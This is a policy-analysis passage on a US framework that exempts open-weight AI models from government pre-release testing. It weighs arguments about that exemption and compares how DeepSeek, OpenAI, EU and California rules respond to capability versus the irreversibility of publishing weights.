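The exception for open weights comes from the framework that officials completed in August to carry out the order, not from the order itself. Officials had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the only evidence for the exception is what people told reporters.

Several reports besides MacCarthy's article agree that the exclusion exists. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy. 高 cites two people who knew about a White House meeting on 4 August, where government advisers told companies that they would not test open-weight models for now. Some of these sources may be the same people, but the reports are consistent, and nothing suggests the White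 House has denied them.

The scope of the exclusion is less certain. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes it as covering models from American companies, while MacCarthy assumes it also includes Chinese ones. The difference may be small in practice, since a Chinese developer is unlikely to voluntarily give the National Security Agency early access to a model.

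#### The arguments about the exclusion

Under the order, a model that does poorly on the government's hacking tests isn't a covered frontier model, whether its weights are open or closed. Open-weight models were less capable than the best closed ones in August and still are, but that doesn't justify a separate exemption, because the order already leaves out models that do poorly. A separate exemption affects only open-weight models capable enough to qualify, which are the kind the government should want to see.

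Supporters of open weights, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, also argue that early restrictions would leave the market to a few closed companies, and that open models help people defend their networks. A month's delay would hurt a start-up more than it would hurt Google. This is a good argument against a compulsory licence, but a weaker one against a voluntary review, which the start-up could decline.

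Others doubt that a review could achieve anything, because users can remove an open model's safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, for example by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. The objection also doesn't apply to the government's tests, which measure how well a model can hack.

The journalist Tony Peng argues that an American ban on a model that fails a review would stop only law-abiding Americans from using it, because published weights spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on rented servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which have to obey US law. Peng is probably right about skilled attackers and MacCarthy about everyone else. But both are describing a ban on weights that are already public. If the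 review happens before publication, the developer still has the only copy, so an American company could act on a bad result by not publishing.

MacCarthy would go further and require a safety review before any model, open or closed, American or foreign, could be sold in the United States. That would give Chinese developers a reason to take part and, MacCarthy argues, give Washington something to bargain with in its talks with Beijing. It would also turn a voluntary scheme into the kind of licence the order forbids, so Congress would have to pass a law.

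The strongest reason to include open-weight models is that defenders need the 30 days of early access more when weights will be public. Early access lets the government and the operators of power grids, hospitals and banks find and repair flaws before attackers can use the new model. The developer of a closed model can close an attacker's account, but once weights are public, repairs are most of the protection anyone has. With the exclusion, defenders may get up to 30 days' notice of a closed model and none of an equally capable open one.

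### Which rules respond to irreversibility?

An irreversible release justifies more testing when the tests can find the fault, as the previous section's calculation showed. Few of these policies and laws follow that reasoning. Some base their requirements on how capable a model is, and others don't depend on either capability or the release model.

| Rule | What it responds to |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's separate approval for weights, and its tests without server-side filters | Irreversibility |
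| DeepSeek's three tiers | Capability, compared with other models |
| OpenAI's fine-tuning tests before it releases weights | Irreversibility |
| The risk levels of OpenAI, Google and Meta | Capability |
| The EU Act's duties for models with systemic risk | Capability, mostly judged by computing power |
| The EU Code's rule that safeguards should suit the release and withstand fine-tuning | Irreversibility |
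| The EU Code's 20 business days | Neither |
| SB 53's computing threshold | Capability, judged by computing power |
| SB 53's revenue threshold for publishing test results | Neither |
| The US government's 30 days of access | Hacking ability, but only in closed models |

The rules that address the irreversibility of publishing weights are all voluntary. They change the kind of test or safeguard for open weights, but none sets a longer testing time. This is sensible up to a point, because a developer would learn less about an open-weight model from a month of testing with the filters on than from a week of serious fine-tuning.

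Capability is a reasonable basis for the other rules, since a weak model can do little harm however a company releases it. But EU and California law would impose the same testing duties on two equally capable models, even if one was hosted and the other's weights were about to be published. The US federal government would ask to see only the hosted model, which its developer could still withdraw.
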